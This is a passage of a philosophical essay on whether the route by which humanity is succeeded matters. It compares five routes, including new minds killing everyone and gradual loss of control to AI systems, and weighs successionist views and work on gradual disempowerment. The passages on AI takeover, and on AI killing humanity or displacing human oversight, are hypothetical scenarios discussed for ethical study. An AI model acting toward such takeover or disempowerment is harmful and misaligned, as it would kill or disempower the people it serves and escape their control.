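Ord's total grows with the length of the future, but the simple bonus doesn't. If welfare always lies between 0 and 10 and a = 1, the bonus lies between −10 and 10 however long history lasts. A history that climbs from 0 to 10 and averages 5 gets a bonus 20 higher than one that falls from 10 to 0 and averages 5.01, but the falling history gains an average of 0.01 per period. After 2,000 periods they are level, and beyond that the falling history is better. If periods are centuries, that takes 200,000 years. Ord says that most species in our position could expect about 10,000 more centuries, by which time the falling history has gained 100 from its higher average.

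Any fixed penalty for how a change came about can be outweighed in the same way. Suppose that forcing a change on people carries a penalty of 50 but raises welfare in every later period by 0.01. After 5,000 periods, the gains equal the penalty.

A long future outweighs the penalty for a single collapse or conquest, but it may not outweigh the penalties for falls that never stop. If a history alternates forever between 2 and 8, and falls count double, each full cycle adds 10 for the two levels and 6 for the rise, then subtracts 12 for the fall, for a total of 4. A history that stays at 5 gains 10 over the same time, so the gap grows with every cycle.

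Making the bonus larger for longer histories would lead to levelling down. With a = 100, the bonus would still matter in a future of 10,000 periods, but the weight on the first generation would be −99, so making that generation worse off by 1 would improve history by 99. A bonus small enough to avoid this is too small to matter in a long future.

### Keeping the path out of the sum

One reply is that some paths are objectionable because they violate rights of the kind Nozick defended, which lie outside Ord's framework. If forcing a change on people violates such a right, a longer future doesn't make it any less wrong, because the violation isn't a quantity to be weighed against the future.

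A constraint protects much less than the pattern view was meant to protect, because it applies to acts and so gives no reason to prefer A to B when the differences are due to luck. It also has to hold when the stakes are enormous. Nozick left open whether people may violate rights to avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror". If they may, and losing a long and happy future counts as such a horror, the length of the future matters again once it is great enough. Someone who wants a threshold above which the constraint gives way could restrict it to horrors that befall people, and deny that the absence of happy future lives is a horror for anyone. If there is no threshold, it would be wrong to force a trivial change on a few people even to save everyone else.

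### A ceiling on value

Another reply is to deny that value keeps growing in proportion to length. Rejecting the additive view isn't enough. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) shows that when our choices leave a large enough population unaffected, many non-additive views rank our options as some additive view would. For example, if a million people have an average welfare of 5, adding 1,000 people at 7 raises the average by about 0.002, and adding 2,000 raises it by about 0.004. Even a view that values only average welfare therefore counts the extra people almost in proportion to their number. To stop a long future outweighing the path, value must have an upper limit, and the future must come close to it.

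William MacAskill, who defended strong longtermism with Greaves, proposed a view with such a ceiling in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on work with Christian Tarsney. He was arguing mainly against the conclusion that the best possible future consists of endless copies of whichever life produces the most welfare for the resources it uses. On his view, saturationism, each new experience adds less value the more similar experiences there already are. In his simplified illustration, one kind of experience contributes a value of x / (x + 1), where x is the welfare concentrated in that kind and its close neighbours. This value is 0.5 when x is 1 and 0.99 when x is 99, and it never reaches 1. With nine kinds in all, a world that repeats a single kind can't reach 6, while a varied world can get close to 9.

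Suppose a forced change lowers a future's value by 0.1 on this scale. A peaceful future that reaches 8.90 is then better than one that reaches 8.95 by force, which is worth only 8.85 after the reduction. Making the forced future longer could add at most 0.05, because values can't exceed 9, so it could never become better than the peaceful one.

Saturationism gives no value to order. MacAskill says that it isn't sensitive to when or where experiences happen, and he keeps a version of anonymity on which two worlds with the same numbers of the same kinds of experience, at the same welfare levels, are equally good. So A and B tie if they contain the same experiences at different times. He allows that whether an experience rises or falls may be part of what kind it is, but this would favour having some of each kind. A pattern theorist has to add the value of order separately and decide how much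 it counts.

It is hard to choose the size of the path penalty. MacAskill prefers a version in which value grows almost in proportion to welfare until there are perhaps trillions of trillions of trillions of very similar experiences. A path penalty of one-ninetieth of the maximum value would then outweigh far more welfare than there has ever been, so it would forbid a forced change today even if billions of lives depended on it. A penalty in proportion to present lives would be more sensible today, but the value of a growing future would outweigh it long before value came near the maximum.

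The ceiling also makes the value of new experiences depend on the past again. If the Egyptians had experiences of some kind, more experiences of that kind are now worth slightly less. MacAskill thinks this is tolerable, because each experience affects the value only of very similar ones, and because it would seem relevant if trillions of exact copies of Egyptian society had already existed.

MacAskill is more worried about very bad worlds, and he regards his view's treatment of them as the strongest argument against it. If badness has a limit too, then in a world that already contains enough suffering of some kind, adding a great deal more of it along with one barely good life can count as an improvement. If badness has no limit, a tiny chance of enough additional suffering can outweigh a near-certain utopia.

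## If humanity is succeeded, does the way it happens matter apart from the result?

A long future can outweigh the path to it only if different paths lead to futures of different value. Suppose instead that conscious non-human minds eventually take humanity's place and fare well, and that their civilisation is the same and lasts equally long however it comes about. In reality, some routes may be more likely than others to lead to such a civilisation, which would be a strong reason to prefer them. Fixing the result removes that reason, so we can ask whether there are any others.

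### Five routes to one civilisation

Under gradual change, people alter their children slightly in each generation, first through their genes and later by replacing tissue with other materials. Each generation approves of the next, and after twenty generations nobody is human. In the fast simulation, people copy their minds into a computer, where the same twenty generations live the same lives in one year of outside time. Under childlessness, people choose not to have children, bring up artificial minds and die of old age. Under loss of control, people hand one task after another to AI systems until humans have no income or influence, and their numbers dwindle, though nobody decides that humanity should end. In the killing, the new minds kill everyone painlessly in one night.

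| Route | Endpoint view | Additive view | Pattern view | Narrative view | Conservationist view | Historical principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | Tie | Best, if it adds twenty generations of good lives | Good, since welfare rises | Good, if each generation builds on the last | Little loss, if people hand their culture on | Just, if nobody forces a step on anyone |
| Fast simulation | Tie | Same as gradual change | Same as gradual change | Same as gradual change | Same, unless people abandon valuable things outside | Just, if those who enter agree |
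| Childlessness | Tie | Nobody loses years of life, but fewer generations live | Good, since welfare rises | Good, if the successors continue what people taught them | Depends on what the successors take up | Just, since nobody has a right that others have children |
| Loss of control | Tie | Worse by whatever people suffer | Worse only if welfare falls and falls count for more than rises | Bad, since people's efforts lead where nobody intended | Bad, if people let valuable institutions and skills lapse | Unclear, since each step may be a free exchange |
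| Killing | Tie | Worse by the years the victims lose | No worse, if the new minds already fare well | Bad, since it cuts off what people were doing | Bad, since it destroys a living culture | Unjust |

The endpoint view ranks all five histories equally because the example gives them the same ending. Someone who thinks the killing is worse must hold either that a history's value depends on more than its ending, or that the killing is wrong even though it doesn't make the history worse.

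On the additive view, the killing is bad because people lose the rest of their lives. If eight billion people would each have had forty more good years, the loss is 320 billion years of life. The smallest of the longtermist scenarios has 10^14 future lives, which at eighty years each is about 25,000 times as many years. So if the result were not fixed, the killing would on this view be better than letting everyone live if it improved the successors' lives by more than one part in 25,000. The additive view also favours gradual change, because twenty more generations get to live and not because it is gentler. If childlessness made room for as many good artificial lives in the meantime, it would be just as good as gradual change.

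The pattern view gives the strangest results. The simple bonus for improvement depends only on the first and last periods, so if people now fare at 6 and the successors fare at 9, every route earns a bonus of 3. Counting falls double changes the score only if welfare drops along the way. If people under loss of control sink to 4 before the successors reach 9, that route loses 2 points. The killing takes one night and leaves only minds that already fare at 9, so average welfare never falls and that route loses no points. A pattern theorist who thinks the killing makes history worse needs a reason other than the pattern, such as the years the victims lose.

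The narrative view is harder to apply to the killing than it may seem. The successors exist thanks to generations of human scientists, and an engineer who spent her life trying to build greater minds than ours has succeeded. But the killing thwarts the goals of nearly everyone else, which probably makes the story a bad one. The verdict then depends partly on how many people wanted such successors.

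On the conservationist view, the route matters even if the final civilisation knows the same songs and languages on every route. For Masny, destroying part of a culture is bad even if someone later recovers it, so successors who killed everyone and then learnt our songs from the archives would still have done something bad. Gradual change has a smaller advantage than this suggests, because some traditions, such as cooking, may mean nothing to the final minds and would disappear on that route too, over twenty generations. Masny could reply that people whose bodies no longer need food have no reason to keep cooking.

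Under Nozick's historical principle, the killing is clearly unjust, though innocent successors might in time acquire a claim to stay on Earth, as Waldron thinks settlers' descendants can. Loss of control is harder to judge. If people freely sold their land and chose to hire machines, each transfer may have been just. Under Nozick's limit on acquisition, people who can't afford food because machines have bought up the farmland may have a complaint, but people who grow richer while their influence fades do not.

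There seems to be no published survey in which people compare several routes to the same final civilisation. Such a survey would be hard to design, because many respondents would assume that successors who had killed everyone couldn't be as good as the others, even if told otherwise.

### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, a process or event, from being extinct, the condition that follows, much as dying differs from being dead. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only insofar as going extinct is bad, for example because it involves suffering and early death. On further-loss views, being extinct is bad too, perhaps because there will be no more happy people or works of art. On pro-extinctionist views, being extinct is better than continuing to exist, though most people who hold such views still condemn killing anyone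 to bring it about. Torres favours an equivalence view, with some qualifications.

On all five routes, *Homo sapiens* goes extinct and the same civilisation replaces it. Whatever is good or bad about that outcome is the same on every route, so people from all three camps can agree on how to rank the routes. Suppose one person scores being extinct at 0, another at −1,000 and a third at +50, but they all score the process of going extinct at −100 if it happens by killing and 0 if it happens by childlessness. All three then rank childlessness 100 points above killing. They disagree about whether it would be better for humanity to survive, which is a different comparison.

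This agreement can break down when a loss depends on how humanity is succeeded. If people value finishing science as a human project, for example, it matters whether the successors learnt physics from us or worked it out again after killing us. Equivalence theorists can also disagree about the killing itself. Torres points out that their verdict on an instant and painless end may depend on whether they think death harms the person who dies. An equivalence theorist who agrees with the Greek philosopher Epicurus that it doesn't would see nothing bad in such a killing, at least if nobody knew it was coming. Most people will take this as a reason to reject Epicurus's view.

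People who say we should avoid human extinction may mean different things. As Torres notes, Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. If the successors count as our descendants in this sense, even killing all eight billion people would be mass murder but not extinction. The deaths would be the same however "human" is defined, which is a reason to say exactly which loss one has in mind.

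Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, argues that impartial concern for welfare gives us no reason to prefer a human future to an equally good artificial one. He points out that civilisation would continue under different minds after an AI takeover, though longtermists often treat a takeover like an asteroid strike that ends civilisation. He thinks we have too little evidence to assume that artificial minds would probably have worse lives, or none worth caring about, and here we are assuming that the successors fare well. He still thinks the deaths of everyone now alive would be a disaster, so he agrees that the route matters because of what it does to the people alive at the time.

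Barnett compares succession with the ordinary replacement of generations, in which everyone alive at one time eventually dies and new people take over. The comparison fits childlessness well, since people live out their lives and leave the world to minds they brought up. It suggests that one group entirely giving way to another is not bad in itself. It fits the killing poorly, because younger generations don't usually kill older ones.

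### Children and strangers

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery accepts very gradual change but rejects replacement. She would allow each generation to improve on the last, as long as it descended from the last with its approval and no group ever replaced another. She compares this with the evolution of humans from apes. As an example of replacement, she imagines chimpanzees raising llamas for meat. The llamas gradually become intelligent and good, then peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

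She prefers the first process out of partiality towards her own kind, which she compares to love for her family. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. She doesn't claim that an impartial judge would feel the same, and she concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value under which only biological humans count. If extinction were almost inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy artificial successor.

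The llamas differ from descendants in ancestry, but they also sterilise the chimpanzees, and sterilising others without their agreement is wrong whoever does it. To test whether descent matters, we should suppose that the chimpanzees chose not to breed, which makes the case much like childlessness. Someone who still objects can't be objecting to the llamas' strangeness either. If we hold the outcome fixed, the final minds are identical on every route, so our remote descendants are as unlike us as the artificial minds would be.

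Family love can still be a reason to prefer gradual change, because each generation leaves the world to children it loves. But adoptive parents love their children too, and people who brought up artificial minds might come to love them. If they did, a childless generation would also leave the world to successors it loved, and the remaining objection would be that those successors weren't its biological descendants. A person may reasonably care about that, as many people care about having grandchildren, but it is harder to see why it would make the history worse from anyone else's point of view.

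The computer scientist Richard Sutton defends AI successors by comparing them to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him asking whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. When the writer David A. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton began his reply by saying there was nothing "sacred about human DNA". That doesn't answer the question about killing, because someone can think human DNA unimportant and still be appalled by eight billion deaths. The comparison with children doesn't justify the killing either, since parents who hope their children will surpass them don't usually want to be murdered by them.

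Others besides Sutton welcome successors. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a May 2026 article, the journalist Sigal Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium of people who want to hand the world over to AI, even if humans go extinct. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though they may not have agreed. "Handing over" suggests that humans would decide to do it, which is true of gradual change and childlessness but not of loss of control or the killing. Someone who would welcome the result by any of the five routes also needs to argue that it doesn't matter whether humans chose it.

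### Weighing others by their connection to us

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has turned partiality into a general theory. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that an agent should value an outcome by adding up everyone's well-being, weighted by how closely each individual is connected to the agent:

S = Σ c(i) × w(i).

Here w(i) is how well individual i fares, and c(i) is a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the agent's identity that individual carries, including memories, values and relationships. The theory is utilitarian if c is 1 for everyone, and egoist if c is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else. In his preferred version, credit for information is divided among the individuals who carry it, so a million identical copies count for little more than one.

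Hendrycks uses the theory to distinguish growth from replacement in both persons and societies. A society grows when new minds take on roles in it and form lasting relationships with its members. He uses the term "pattern terraforming" for what results when billions of interchangeable AI agents suddenly run everything. He would admit new minds only as fast as society can assimilate them.

With the result fixed, however, gradual change scores higher on the formula for a different reason. Connectedness, as he measures it, depends on how much information the final minds share with us, so the same final minds count for the same amount on every route. The routes differ in who lives in between. Suppose that four intermediate generations each fare at 8 and have connectedness to us of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Together they add 6.4 + 4.8 + 3.2 + 1.6 = 16, which is missing from the history with the killing.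 On this theory, then, gradual change is better because people connected to us get to live well, and how the final minds replace us has no value of its own.

### Successors after a catastrophe

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça propose creating artificial successors as insurance against human extinction. If runaway climate change or a pandemic were going to wipe out humanity, they would want AI successors ready to carry on, though they don't think replacing humanity would be ideal. Alexandre Erler replied in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction. He also doubts that the plan would work if the catastrophe were a hostile superintelligent AI, because a friendly AI strong enough to protect the successors from it should also be able to protect us.

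Their proposal separates two things that the killing combines, the deaths and the succession. Suppose a natural virus kills everyone in one night and the prepared successors start up the next morning. The same people lose the same years of life as in the killing, and the same civilisation follows, so on the additive view the two histories are equally good. On a historical principle they differ, because the successors in the virus case have wronged nobody and received their place as a kind of bequest. Sen's distinction between people who starve by misfortune and people whom others starve gives a consequentialist a way to agree that the histories differ.

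Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that the successors might lack subjective experience and still be psychologically continuous with us, connected to us by a chain of memories, beliefs and desires. Erler finds this coherent but unattractive. He asks how many of us would want extra years in a condition like sleepwalking, even if we became extraordinarily skilled at writing or chess during them. He thinks the case for successors is much stronger if they are conscious.

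He also describes a route missing from the table. In what he calls benign extinction, humanity disappears but its individual members survive by becoming part of a posthuman species. In malignant extinction, the individuals disappear too. If people could change so much and still survive, benign extinction would avoid even the natural deaths that childlessness involves. But whether they would survive depends on disputed questions about personal identity. If a person's mind changes a little each year for a thousand years, until nothing of the original remains, it is unclear whether that person has survived or slowly been replaced by someone else.

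### Is speed bad in itself?

Panickssery prefers gradual change, but she thinks a fast simulation of it might also be fine. A computer would accurately simulate her and her family, their descendants would evolve inside it at enormous speed, and those descendants would then come out and repopulate the world. The simulation would have to contain every intermediate generation in full, because she values her children for themselves and not as a means to grandchildren. She also considers editing her own genes one at a time until she became like one of her remote descendants. She is unsure about this, but thinks she might accept it if she could reflect on each step and endorse it.

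She is right to make the intermediate lives the condition. The people in the simulation can't tell how fast the computer is running. They grow up, fall in love and argue with their parents at what seems to them the usual pace, and running the program more slowly would change none of it. So when summing value over time, it makes sense to measure time as they experience it. If twenty generations live through 500 years at a level of 7, the total is 3,500, but by a clock outside the computer the same lives take a year and total 7. Hendrycks's connectedness also fades with the number of handovers, however long they take. If each generation keeps nine-tenths of what it received from the last, a little over 12% remains after twenty generations at any speed.

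Speed does matter to anyone who stays outside the change. Within a year, beings they have never met and don't understand replace their relatives. The change is over before they can get to know the newcomers, discuss what is happening or object, so a fast change can deprive people of a say without taking any life from them.

Outside the simulation, fast change usually means leaving out steps, and it matters which ones. Suppose engineers could build the final minds tomorrow, so that the twenty generations in between never exist. Under gradual change, those generations would have lived their lives, approved each step and passed on the culture. On the additive view, the missing lives are a loss, but the loss would disappear if the final minds' civilisation began five centuries earlier and still ended at the same time. Consent doesn't require twenty generations either, because the people now alive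 could decide on the whole change at once, with a better idea of where it led than any single step would give them. They could also pass on their culture directly by teaching the new minds for a lifetime, as happens under childlessness.

If a single large step preserves all this, it is difficult to say what is wrong with it. Some people would still prefer a slower pace because they want to recognise the world they grow old in. This is a good reason to go slowly, since it is part of how well their lives go. But it gives no reason to space out the steps once everyone living through the change is happy with the speed.

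### Approval one step at a time

Panickssery requires each generation to approve of the next, but the apes we descend from never approved of us. Her comparison with evolution therefore supports only the requirement of descent.

Each generation can approve of the next even if the first would reject the eventual result. Suppose values fall on a scale from 0 to 20, and each generation accepts successors one point above it. The first generation, at 0, would refuse to leave the world to anyone above 5, yet twenty generations later the world belongs to people at 20. Approval also depends on the size of each step. If the same change had come in a few larger steps, every generation might have refused.

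Giving the first generation a veto would avoid this result, but no generation has a special claim to count as the first. Many Europeans in 1500 would have refused to be succeeded by a society that tolerates atheists and lets women vote, and it's good that they couldn't prevent it. Requiring only that each generation approve the next step is too weak, because a slow enough process could then lead anywhere, including to values that almost everyone now finds cruel. Asking the final generation is useless, because the successors would probably be glad to exist however they came about, even if they had killed us.

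How much a generation's approval counts depends partly on how it came about. If people change their minds because they have heard good arguments or got to know the beings they used to fear, their new approval is worth something. If an implant makes people like implants, their approval of the next one shows only that the first one changed their preferences. Many cases will fall in between, since outside influences shape everyone's values. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them, and that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. They expect AI systems to produce and spread a growing share of culture. If so, AI would partly shape the values by which people judge the next transfer of power to it.

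In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), Jan Kulveit argues that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about. He therefore expects cultural evolution to produce ideologies that relieve the discomfort by presenting the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable. If he is right, widespread approval of succession would be weaker evidence that it was a good idea. But explaining why people find a belief attractive doesn't show that it is false. Our preference for our own kind also has an evolutionary explanation, and Panickssery doesn't think this is a reason to give it up.

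The first generation could instead approve a procedure in which each generation decides on the next step, with full information about where the steps seem to be heading, and may stop or go back. The first generation can then have authorised a destination that it would have disliked, just as people who set up a democracy authorise laws that they would have voted against. But this works only as long as later generations really can stop.

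### Slow change that nobody chose

Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose that ability without any AI trying to seize power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because they depend on people. Firms need customers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and wages have taken around 60% for over a century. States need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do the work better, this dependence ends. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't, and a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Rich firms can then use their money to influence politics and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

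*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent or defining event behind it. This distinguishes it from the gradual change Panickssery imagines, though both take generations. Everyone involved may approve of their own actions. A manager is pleased to cut costs, and a lonely man is glad of an AI companion that never loses patience with him. But as Cohen said of Chamberlain's fans, people can agree to each transaction without agreeing to the society that results from them all.

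The early steps may also be the most attractive. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise while automation is partial and collapse before it is complete. If workers judge each step by its effect on their pay, they will welcome automation for years, and by the time wages fall they may have lost the bargaining power to stop it. They sincerely approved of the higher wages at each step, but not of where automation was leading.

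A better test of whether people chose a change is whether they could have stopped it by refusing. Someone who replaces her staff with machines because she would otherwise go bankrupt has agreed in a sense, but a competitor would have done the same thing if she had refused. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Humanity can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, since people may become unable to agree on a goal or carry it out. In that case, people may never vote for the outcome because no vote would ever change it.

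The scenario may not happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. That assumption matters for the forecast, but the question of value requires only that such a history is possible.

How bad disempowerment would be depends on which of two versions occurs. In what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. This is bad on any view that counts people's welfare along the way. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps growing richer, while they lose influence over where the world is going. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing although their cultures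 are marginal in the states around them. They think relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends.

With the result fixed, part of that loss disappears, since the successors build an equally good civilisation on every route. People still lose the chance to decide. A woman might leave her house to a neighbour in her will, or the neighbour might come to own it because she gradually lost track of her affairs. Suppose she lives there comfortably until she dies in either case, and would have chosen the neighbour anyway. She still loses something in the second case, because what happened to her house wasn't up to her. This is a much smaller loss than being murdered for the house, and an additive theorist who thinks that deciding such things is part of a good life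 can count it too.
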